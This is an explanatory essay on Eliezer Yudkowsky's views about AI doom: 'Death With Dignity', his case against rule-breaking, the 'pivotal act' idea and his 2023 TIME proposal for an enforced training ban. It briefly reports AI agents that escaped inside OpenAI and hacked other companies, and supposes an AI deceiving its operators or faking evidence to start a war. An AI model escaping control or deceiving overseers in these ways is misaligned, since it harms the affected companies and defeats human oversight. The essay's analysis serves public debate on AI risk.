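# Eliezer Yudkowsky on ethics and violence under expected AI doom: "Death With Dignity", the TIME article and his later statements

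## What did "Death With Dignity" say, and was it meant seriously?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He expects that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. In the New York Times profile *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), the reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him.

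The forecast rests on the difficulty of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is far more capable than they are. MIRI (2024) recounts in a strategy update that Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. By December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, was writing that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

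On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum whose members have argued about AI risk for years. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Since he thought survival was unattainable, he said people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky was pessimistic about both the technical work and the politics. He thought MIRI had failed, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's schemes could not work in time, and that Chris Olah's efforts to read the inner workings of neural networks would deliver too little. He imagined someone at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, using tools like Olah's and finding signs that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do, and nobody would know, because detecting that a system may be planning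 to kill you does not tell you how to build one that won't. With ambiguous evidence and rivals close behind, the project would continue, and the warning signal would soon vanish. On the politics, he expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Someone who believes all this has trouble getting out of bed to work on the problem. Doubling the chance of survival, Yudkowsky wrote, would only take it "from 0% to 0%". So he offered a goal that people could reach, which was to help humanity die with more dignity. In his view, it is more dignified if the managers of the fatal project go ahead despite a serious warning than if nobody had tried to produce one. He also counted MIRI's failed research as adding dignity, because without it people might have died wondering whether alignment would have been easy if anyone had tried.

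He applied the same standard to conduct, and concluded that doom is no excuse for lying or breaking ethical rules. That part of the post uses two terms from moral philosophy. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their consequences. Deontology is the view that ethics consists of rules, such as those against lying and killing, that hold even when breaking them seems beneficial.

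### Dignity in bits

Yudkowsky defined an action's dignity as the amount by which it raises humanity's log odds of survival, measured in bits. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit, which raises a survival chance of *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
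|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Each row is worth the same in dignity, but the rows differ greatly in how much they improve the chance of survival. The bit at 50% adds about 167 times as much as the bit at 0.1%. Plotted against log odds, the chance of survival makes an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky called it the logistic success curve and placed Earth at its flat lower end. Bits still add up, and about ten of them would raise the chance from 0.1% to 50%. He acknowledged that enough dignity would mean not dying at all, then told readers not to get their hopes up. He did expect that some part of his own picture might turn out to be wrong in a helpful direction, and that a world with more bits would be better placed to take advantage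 of it.

Yudkowsky first asked himself in the post whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. "Don't be ridiculous," he replied. Under his definition, giving up earns no dignity because it adds nothing to the log odds of survival. He did admit to trying less hard than before. He did not regret having worked himself to partial burnout when survival looked more like 50%, because effort raises the chance of survival most around that point.

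Each bit is worth the same amount of dignity anywhere on the curve, so dignity gives no reason to work harder in the middle than at the bottom. Only the chance of survival does, and Yudkowsky was measuring by survival, not dignity, when he explained how he had rationed his own effort over the years.

A commenter on LessWrong found a case where maximising the chance of survival conflicts with maximising average log odds. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives humanity a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But in log odds, the gamble's two outcomes score about −9.96 and −6.63 bits, for an average of −8.30, while a sure 0.5% scores −7.64. By that measure the gamble is no better than a sure 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log odds would turn down the better chance of survival. They could also prefer not to learn how bad things are, because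 learning which of the two chances is the real one lowers the expected score. That would be awkward for Yudkowsky, who insists throughout the post on facing reality.

The best answer, from the same comment thread, is that dignity is a short-term proxy for the long-term goal of maximising the plain probability of survival. A gambler who expects to make many more bets should not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because a loss would leave them nothing to bet with. They do better to aim for steady proportional gains. Similarly, it makes sense to aim for gains in log-odds while survival is unlikely and there will be more chances to improve it.

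That removes most of the problem, because between two projects with certain effects, the one that adds more log odds always adds more survival probability too. The two measures can disagree only when a project is a gamble or when we are unsure how likely survival already is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity's prospects are really 50%, and a 90% chance that they are 0.1%. If a project adds one bit of log odds in either case, about 95% of the expected increase in survival probability comes from the hopeful case. Someone who cared only about maximising survival would therefore plan mostly for that case. Yudkowsky told people not to, on the grounds that those who let themselves assume one comforting thing go on to assume several more and soon lose touch with the facts. This claim about how people behave under stress is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

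### How much of it was a joke

The post's April Fool's Day date gave readers reason to doubt that it was serious. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes it as "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke. In the post's last question, Q6, Yudkowsky has an imagined reader ask whether it is all a prank. "Why, of course!" he answers, then adds that it is really a preview of what he might need to say later, if things got that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true. Just before this exchange, he had explained that people liable to panic should have "an easy line of retreat". Q6 provides one by letting anyone who would rather not believe the post treat it as a joke.

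Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, soon clarified the post in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He said that the title and Q6 were jokes, and that the rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, with no more exaggeration than usual. He added that "0%" was a loose way of saying a very small number, and that the line about a preview was also part of the joke, because Yudkowsky was describing what he already thought.

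MIRI had not adopted a policy either. Bensinger pointed out that neither a belief that doom is likely nor a way of framing one's motives is a strategy. Much of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought the chance of success very low, but MIRI had not given up and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. Nor did they all share Yudkowsky's forecast. When Bensinger had surveyed colleagues about a year earlier, the five who answered put the chance of things going badly at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Three of them were far from certain, though Bensinger himself noted that the sample was small.

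Yudkowsky had stated the post's central idea, without any joke, more than four months before April Fool's Day, which shows that he meant it seriously. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, someone asked him what researchers should work on. He replied that he did not know, that he saw no way out through hard work alone, and that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". By "mainline" he meant the course of events he expected.

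### The quarrel over morale

Many readers took the post seriously and disliked it. A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected it with an obscenity and argued that, whatever the odds, adopting dignity as the goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU did not expect to fight as hard for dignity as for a future worth having and, if the world survived, did not want to look back on having settled for less.

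Bensinger read this as a dispute about psychology, not the forecast. He thought each attitude guards against the other's failure, since people who refuse to contemplate defeat may lose sight of reality, while those who contemplate it all day may lose the will to work. He advised readers to try both and keep whichever helped. Another commenter proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, to cheer people up without changing the argument. A longer reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, takes its title from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the hand. It accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival. It objects only to the mindset, which the writer finds depressing and expects to make improving those odds harder.

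Readers reported mixed effects. One said the post had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment, another said it had brought them to tears, and a third blamed it for months of poor mental health. Because these readers chose to comment, their reports can't show whether the post increased or reduced effort overall. They are still evidence against it as general advice, since Yudkowsky recommended dignity as a way to keep people working, and it did the reverse for some of his most sympathetic readers. Those readers have little reason to think in terms of dignity and could simply aim to improve the log odds of survival.

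### What became of the outlook

Within two years MIRI had adopted a new, less resigned strategy. In its January 2024 update, it still thought it "very unlikely" that alignment research would succeed in time. But the release of ChatGPT had changed the public conversation, and politicians and ordinary readers had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, including when Yudkowsky argued in TIME in March 2023 for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. MIRI now found the situation "a little less bleak" than a year before. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and sought an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

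MIRI called such policy efforts very unlikely to save anyone, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. This is the reasoning of the 2022 post without the word "dignity". A colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's real advantage and that she expected more from persuading the AI companies than from regulation in the next few years.

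The forecast has barely changed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., August 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-authored, still gave human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers built superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also said that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it. The next month Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

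Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) published a post under the same title on the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026 (So8res is Soares's username). Most of the news they reviewed was grim, including AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. But the tone was very different from 2022. They were giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and asked readers to pass them on because "we need all hands on deck".

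Soares was more explicit about hope in a podcast interview the following month, which *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported. He thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, but added, "I don't think it's inevitable." The OpenAI hacking incident had encouraged him because it let the public see part of his argument confirmed and, as far as anyone knows, did no lasting harm. He also recalled C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the atomic bomb, which says that the bomb, if it must come, should find people playing tennis. Soares wanted it to find them lobbying their governments for non-proliferation treaties.

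## Why does Yudkowsky say near-certain doom is no reason to break ethical rules?

Someone who expects everyone to die soon might conclude that rules against lying or theft have lost their point. Hardly anything could make matters worse, so any act with a small chance of helping looks worth trying. In "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky argues against this by answering an imagined questioner who keeps proposing ways round the rules. Taken out of the dialogue, his argument runs roughly as follows:

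1. Nobody should plan as if a doubtful scheme will work just because they are dead if it doesn't.
2. In a field as unforgiving as AI alignment, schemes that look workable in theory nearly always fail in practice.
3. Breaking ethical rules does indirect harm, which the people proposing it tend to leave out.
4. So no extreme unethical act would really save the world, and giving up one's ethics for such an act buys nothing.

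### Betting on a convenient world

The questioner first proposes to act as if a clever scheme will work, despite good arguments that it won't. They reason that if the arguments are right, everyone dies anyway, so all the value lies in the possible worlds where the scheme succeeds. Yudkowsky's practical objection is that people who make one comforting assumption go on to make more. Suppose each assumption has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. Someone who makes one is planning for a world that has a 20% chance of being the real one. With two assumptions the chance falls to 4%, and with five it falls to 0.03%, or about one in 3,000. Yudkowsky thought a person could reasonably make at most one such bet ever, and that people who reason this way don't keep count.

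He also expected that survival, if it came, would come from a lucky break nobody had predicted rather than from somebody's favourite long shot, and that the break would go to people who still had the resources and good sense to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are fifty possible lucky breaks, each with a 0.1% chance. Someone who prepares for only one of them has a 0.1% chance of being helped. The chance that at least one of the fifty happens is nearly 5%, so general preparation does better even if it works for only a fifth of them. Betting on a single break makes more sense if it is much likelier than the rest and people can tell which one it is.

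*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compares humanity to a losing player of Magic: The Gathering, who should play for the cards that could still win, called "outs". The comparison is weak because the player knows what is in their deck and can work out what those cards are, while nobody knows what could still save humanity. One commenter advised readers to imagine someone screaming this at them until they knew it in their bones. landfish, who wrote the essay, agreed that finding outs is very hard and said that playing to them mostly means looking for them. But landfish defended working on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts are unlikely to come together. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, since a researcher can spend years on a method with a 20% chance of success without asking anyone to behave as though it had already succeeded.

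### Plans that work on paper

Yudkowsky expected schemes to do worse in practice than in theory. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he gave it perhaps a 50% chance in reality. If it seemed to have a 40% chance, he gave it 0%. He compared alignment to computer security and to rocket prototypes, where being wrong about something basic usually makes the rocket explode sooner rather than land on target with half the fuel.

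The numbers are guesses, but a steep discount makes sense because a frightened person considers many schemes and keeps the one that looks best. The more schemes they consider, the more likely it is that the chosen one looks good only because they have missed something. Yudkowsky also suspected that people who invent desperate schemes judge them poorly, since they dismiss criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He therefore expected most such schemes to do harm, partly by drawing resources away from more realistic work.

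### The bank robbery and the comforting lie

The argument so far applies to bad plans in general. The ethical argument begins when the questioner asks whether to lie and say that everything is fine. The lie would keep the public calm, and a group that exaggerated the hope could raise more money from supporters.

Yudkowsky answers with the example of robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people immediately think of the cost of insuring banks, the chance of getting caught, the damage to the robber's reputation, and what would happen to trust if everyone with a good cause did the same. To them these are consequences like any others, so consequentialism plainly forbids the robbery. Other people count only the money that reaches the poor, and treat the other harms as arguments against consequentialism when they are consequences a consequentialist should count. This mistake is known as naive consequentialism.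 Yudkowsky compared the people who make it to film villains whose grand plan the audience knows will fail. He told them to stop calculating and go by their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

Lying to keep people calm causes the same hidden harms. If good people lie whenever it seems useful, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they lose the ability to coordinate with others or among themselves. If a lucky break came, they would need quick cooperation from the people they had deceived.

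Anyone can believe they see all the consequences. Yudkowsky's test is whether a person finds the hidden downsides in a new case that resembles bank robbery but differs in the details. The questioner protests that they already know not to rob banks, and he replies that they have in effect just proposed it again. He was not sure he could teach people to find these downsides. When the questioner says that some of his fans don't seem safe to be around, he answers that he failed to teach them what he knows, and that he would have warned them not to try if he had understood this earlier.

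### Why a good reason isn't enough

In two essays from October 2008, Yudkowsky argued that people should distrust even a careful argument for breaking an ethical rule. In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", he argued that evolution has shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing that they do it for the good of the group. He called this running on "corrupted hardware". Someone's conclusion that the tribe would benefit if they cheated their way to power is weak evidence that it would, because a human brain tends to reach that conclusion whether or not it is true. He said that in the standard puzzle where one murder is certain to save five lives, murder would be right for an AI without such biases, but that no human could ever be as certain as the puzzle requires.

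"Ethical Injunctions" makes this a rule of conduct. Some acts should stay off limits even when they seem right, because the person is more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception. Suppose people face 100,000 temptations to do something terrible for a good cause, and 100 of these are real exceptions. If their judgement is right 95% of the time, they will correctly approve 95 of the exceptions and wrongly approve 4,995 of the others. Fewer than 2% of the acts they approve will be justified.

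The result depends on real exceptions being rare, and someone could object that they are more common when the end of the world is at stake. If one case in ten were a real exception, the same people would be right about two-thirds of the acts they approved. Yudkowsky's rule is a very strong presumption rather than an absolute ban, and in the same essay he described a possible exception. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry to keep heavy water from the German nuclear programme. A watchman had agreed to overlook their presence because they told him they were fleeing the Gestapo, and their leader, Knut Haukelid, decided not to warn him. Eighteen people died, but Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn the sinking.

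### The price of failure

Yudkowsky's argument in the 2022 post is also conditional. He allowed that breaking one's ethics might be open to debate if it would actually save the world. He thought it wouldn't, and asked, "Even if you have a price, should you be that cheap?" He wrote that his own ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure". He concluded that he was a "relatively safe" person to stand next to while the world ends, though someone with no idea what was coming would be safer still. He declined to promise that he would play nice, but he mostly expected to because he foresaw no alternatives worth taking.

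Threshold deontology is the view that moral rules hold until keeping them would lead to enough harm. Human extinction would pass almost anyone's threshold, so a person with this view who faced extinction would keep the rules only if they predicted that breaking them wouldn't prevent it.

The argument that "you will fail anyway" is weaker for more hopeful people. One more bit of log odds raises the chance of survival far more at 50% than at 0.1%, so a successful violation would achieve much more. Many people who worked on AI risk in 2022 were more hopeful than Yudkowsky, including some of his colleagues at MIRI. The argument gives them little reason to behave well, so they have to rely on the arguments about trust and self-deception. Those don't depend on doom, and would count against robbing banks for charity even in a world without computers. Hopeful people also have more to lose, because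 at 50% losing a bit lowers the chance of survival by as much as gaining one raises it.

Landfish wanted the "outs" essay to keep hope alive, and so had more need of such a restraint. Asked whether the advice encourages crazy or violent acts, Landfish replied that most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work", for the reasons Yudkowsky had given, and that playing to your outs doesn't justify bad plans. But people who carry out a violent plan usually think it is a good one. Several commenters weren't reassured. One argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so advice that helps most readers could still do harm overall if it led even a few to destructive plans. Landfish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to rash destruction tend to be bad at it, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese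 cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is only partly reassuring, because the attack killed more than a dozen people and a botched attack can discredit a cause as much as a competent one.

"Dignity" does have an advantage here. Another commenter suggested that people can still tell which of two plans is more dignified when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero. The word makes them hesitate before lying or hurting someone, which "outs" does not. Yudkowsky similarly called dignity a faster way to reach the answer that a full calculation would give.

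### When a tiny gain counts

Yudkowsky's definition of dignity causes a problem for his argument about ethics. He counts any gain in log odds as dignity, so research can be worth doing even if the chance of survival rounds to 0% both before and after. But when the questioner proposes breaking a rule, Yudkowsky asks whether doing so would "really actually" save the world, a test that hardly any of the work he praises would pass.

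In comments collected on LessWrong's page *All of rank-biserial's Comments + Replies*, rank-biserial argued that people should adopt strategies that break ethical rules if they add even 0.00001 to the odds of success. If that means adding 0.00001 to the probability of survival, it would save 80,000 lives on average, with eight billion people alive. If it means 0.00001 bits of log odds, starting from a 0.1% chance, it would save about 55. One reply asked which rank-biserial meant and, more importantly, argued that most people misjudge such tiny gains, often expecting an act to help when it does harm. A commenter called Shmi added that thinking you have found a loophole is itself a sign that you can't evaluate the odds.

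Rank-biserial had already given an example in an earlier comment, imagining a third world war as "a great thing" because the two sides would destroy each other's data centres and chip factories. Someone replied that a world war would more likely make governments take notice of AI and spend trillions of dollars racing to build it, and everyone would die sooner. Nobody can test either prediction, but the reply is at least as plausible, and rank-biserial's account leaves that possibility out.

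Yudkowsky joined the exchange when rank-biserial listed ways to slow AI down, among them a cartel of developers, a halt to the supply of advanced chips and sanctions on AI researchers. He asked whether the attempt would succeed, and whether three or six more years would let the world survive. Rank-biserial conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan, then, was to do the bad thing and almost certainly die anyway. This is the same test as before, and it doesn't answer someone who cares about small gains. But he added that people who assume that throwing away their ethics must achieve something positive only harm the worlds that might have survived. He needs this claim because if breaking the rules lowers the odds of survival, it fails by the standard of dignity too.

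The claim is easier to defend when applied to the people who are right about fewer than 2% of the violations they approve. On average, their violations improve the odds only if the gain when they are right is more than fifty times the loss when they are wrong. That seems very unlikely for conspicuous acts and for lies to the public, since Yudkowsky expects any rescue to depend on people who trust one another. It is less obvious for a small lie that nobody would ever discover. A commenter called jbash complained that people can cite unintended consequences to cover mere reluctance to break rules, because it is easy to stop looking for effects once you have the conclusion you want. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have worked out the effects of a single act. It has less force against a general policy of keeping the rules, which is meant for people who know they can't work out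 those effects.

### The pivotal act

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022), Yudkowsky argued that the first group with a sufficiently powerful and obedient AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one large step that stops everyone else from building an AI that kills everybody. His usual example was to have the AI burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He said that he didn't advocate this and had chosen it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require. He said the acts he took seriously were too far outside acceptable opinion to discuss.

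He would also accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He meant to show how far researchers were from achieving even that, and he thought that anyone who got so far could soon reduce the risk much further. Even so, the threshold suggests how much risk he would accept if the world really were going to be saved.

This does not strictly contradict what he had written in April. A pivotal act requires an aligned AI of superhuman ability, which nobody knew how to build, and "AGI Ruin" also argues that no weaker act would be enough. So people with ordinary means still have no unethical act that would work. But Yudkowsky clearly does not object in principle to one group forcing its decision on everyone else.

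Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who used to work at MIRI, criticised such plans in April 2022, two months before "AGI Ruin" appeared. He argued that an AI project that intends to shut down all the others does harm long before it can act, because it gives rivals and governments reason to fear it and race against it, and its own staff reason to distrust one another. Yudkowsky accuses would-be bank robbers of overlooking this kind of indirect harm. Critch thought a halt could instead come from many people and institutions, for instance if demonstrations of the danger persuaded governments to regulate.

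Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with a gentler example, in which the group would use its AI to run fast emulations of the best human thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and step in only where necessary. This plan would destroy less property, but a single group would still be policing everyone else, so rivals would have much the same reason to fear it. "AGI Ruin" gives a stronger answer, that institutions may not have time to act. GPUs are everywhere, and Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. If he is right about the speed, Critch's alternative could come too late. But in 2008 he warned about small groups that believe an emergency obliges them to take control for everyone's good, and by the standard he set then, the members of such a group should put little trust in their own certainty.

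## Did his 2023 TIME article call for violence?

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky had imagined one small group using its AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Nine months later, in an article that TIME published on 29 March 2023, he instead asked governments to ban large training runs worldwide and, as a last resort, to enforce the ban by airstrike, even against a country that had never agreed to it. He did not ask any private person to hurt anyone. Whether the article called for violence depends partly on the definition of violence.

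### The proposal

Yudkowsky was answering an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from new technology. The signatories wanted all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he didn't sign, because he believed making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years or more.

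Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. They would immediately sign agreements to keep the work from moving abroad and track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

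The next day a reporter read Yudkowsky's phrase "literally everyone on Earth will die" to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The American Presidency Project's transcript records laughter. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had a "comprehensive process" for AI and thanked the reporter for the drama. Neither mentioned airstrikes, the main subject of much of the argument online.

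### What he wrote and what people quoted

Yudkowsky did not write the phrases "bomb datacenters" or "nuke datacenters", which critics often attribute to him. He called these quotations fabricated in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay that followed an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The paraphrase "bomb datacenters" is misleading rather than false. An airstrike is a kind of bombing, but the phrase leaves out that states would carry it out, and only to enforce an international ban that someone had defied. The phrase would also cover an individual attacking his local data centre with a truck bomb, which nothing in the article supports.

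"Nuke datacenters" misstates what Yudkowsky called for. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* made a similar mistake when it reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that wouldn't stop their research. The headline is closer to the truth than the story, because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he thought that advanced AI built under present conditions would lead to extinction.

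On 31 March he explained that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation: a coalition might destroy a data centre with conventional weapons, and the country that owned it might respond with nuclear ones. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The original wording supports this explanation, since a government planning a nuclear attack would hardly describe itself as running "some risk" of an exchange. But he did not say in the article who would use nuclear weapons first, and he was too quick to assume that only people who had been lied to could misread it.

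### Lawful force and unlawful violence

A reader who quotes the article correctly can still object that an airstrike is violent whoever orders it. Yudkowsky partly agreed in a note of 30 March. He had learned from George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein that politics rests on force and that honest writers admit it. People who defy a law go to jail, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. Enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He thought that threatening such things was not very different morally from doing them. He had stated the harm openly so that opponents could argue that it was too great, and he resented those who cited his frankness as proof that he was calling for violence.

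His defence relies on a distinction between lawful force and unlawful violence. People who say they oppose violence don't usually mean that they want to abolish the police. Yudkowsky thinks that laws against building new housing are wrong, and that armed officers ultimately enforce them. But he also thinks that shooting a city councillor for enforcing them would harm society, and that the shooter would be misusing language by calling the councillor violent. He does not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. He allows that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

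The difference, he explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, is that force in a well-run state is "predictable and avoidable" and comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn. Anyone who pays their taxes knows that the state won't shoot them over taxes. Such force can still be terribly unjust, as when a lord takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest, but the peasant at least knows how to stay safe.

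A commenter under the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states can be relied on to punish predictably or that everyone else who uses force is a vigilante. States can be capricious too, for instance when prosecutors have wide discretion over whom to charge. The commenter argued that Parliament was justified in using force against Charles I in the English Civil War because it was loyal to rules that the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. Another commenter brought up the American revolutionaries, and a third added that their leaders claimed to be defending rights that English law already recognised.

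The examples show that a state's use of force can be unpredictable, and that rebels sometimes have the better claim to be upholding the law. Yudkowsky can accept both points, since he was describing an ideal state and had already allowed for cases like John Brown's. But they do mean that an airstrike has to meet his own standard, and that he can't justify one merely by pointing out that a government would order it.

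A strike would largely meet this standard for a government building a forbidden data centre, because the coalition would warn it in advance and it could avoid the strike by shutting the place down. But if its leaders ignored the warning and the conflict turned nuclear, millions of people on both sides could die, and there would have been no rule they could follow to stay safe. The standard also depends on accurate intelligence. A government can't shut down a data centre it doesn't have, just as Iraq in 2003 could not surrender weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. One critic of the article suggested that a hostile AI might fake evidence of a data centre to start a war.

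Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Without it, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The strike shows that states sometimes act this way, but it is a poor example of lawful force, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. Its benefits are also disputed, since Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear work in secret. And because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, Osirak is a poor guide to the case that most alarmed Yudkowsky's readers, a strike on a nuclear-armed country.

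### Risking a nuclear war

Yudkowsky's argument for making the threat explicit uses standard deterrence logic. In his example, the United States, Britain and China come to believe that a large Russian GPU cluster might kill everyone, and they would destroy it even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. If Russia expects them to back down, it may build the cluster and start a war that neither side wanted, so they should tell Russia well in advance what they will do. This holds even if they are wrong about AI, because Russia needs to know what they believe. In 2026 he applied the same reasoning to North Korea, which he said had around 50 nuclear bombs. He doubted that it would use them over a data centre, but he did not think the risk should stop the United States and China from acting.

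He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. "I expect that we all die," he wrote on 31 March. He included the threat because he thought it would be impossible to get every country to agree voluntarily to a ban, but that a coalition willing to strike might succeed without Russia.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. One of them wrote on the movement's online forum that the article was a reminder to reject naive consequentialism, the error Yudkowsky warned against in "Death With Dignity". Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only describing how a serious treaty works. The critic correctly answered that attacking countries that never signed is not treaty enforcement.

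But naive consequentialists overlook the indirect harms of what they propose, and Yudkowsky had himself listed starvation, war and nuclear retaliation. The charge of naive consequentialism is stronger when applied to how a threatened country would behave. Another post on the forum asked readers to imagine Xi Jinping threatening airstrikes on data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The writer put the chance of American compliance below 1%, because giving in would invite further ultimatums, and thought the Americans would be more likely to hide their data centres and speed up their research. China would then have to back down or start a war, and its threat would have made nuclear war more likely without making AI safer.

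Yudkowsky's coalition would be in a better position than Xi. It would include most of the great powers, it would have stopped its own training runs first, and it could try diplomacy and sanctions before sending bombers. Obeying it would also be less humiliating than obeying a lone rival. Even so, a nuclear-armed government that thought the danger was imaginary would have much the same reasons to refuse. The writer also thought that governments frightened enough to sign such a treaty could rely on gentler measures, such as cutting off a holdout's chips and internet access. Those measures should come first, but the coalition would still have to decide what to do if they failed.

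The same writer granted that the plan might make sense to someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky. Some invented numbers show how much the case for a strike depends on that certainty. Suppose that a strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, so it kills 200 million on average. Without a strike, there is some chance that the data centre leads to the death of all eight billion people now alive. The table gives the average number of lives that the strike saves, before subtracting the 200 million. In the middle column, the strike removes the danger completely, while in the last column it removes only a tenth of the danger because the builders start again somewhere else.

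| Chance that the data centre leads to extinction | Lives saved if the strike removes all the danger | Lives saved if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7,920 million | 792 million |
| 15% | 1,200 million | 120 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million |

The strike prevents more deaths than it causes if the chance of extinction is above 2.5% in the first case, or above 25% in the second. Between those figures, at 15% for example, the answer depends on how well the strike works. That may be why one reader of the article called the plan "absolutely insane" for anybody who put the risk below 20%, while another thought that 10 to 20% might be enough to justify it.

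The relevant risk is the one from a single data centre, which could be far smaller than the risk from AI as a whole. Yudkowsky had also advised people to be very suspicious of desperate plans that work on paper, so by his own advice he should expect a strike to achieve less than planned.

The calculation counts only people alive today. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, accused Yudkowsky's camp of using longtermism, the view that we have strong duties to the vast number of people who might live in the future, to excuse present suffering. Counting those people would strengthen the case for a strike, but someone who expects AI to kill everybody now alive can make the case without them.

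### Would a ban need a police state?

Haldar also argued that enforcing the ban would require an all-seeing police state. Officials would have to inspect every data centre, and GPUs would have to report suspicious work to them. Since people could also train an AI on ordinary processors, the surveillance would spread to all computing and end encryption. The authorities would monitor chip factories and electricity use, and would later ban other technologies.

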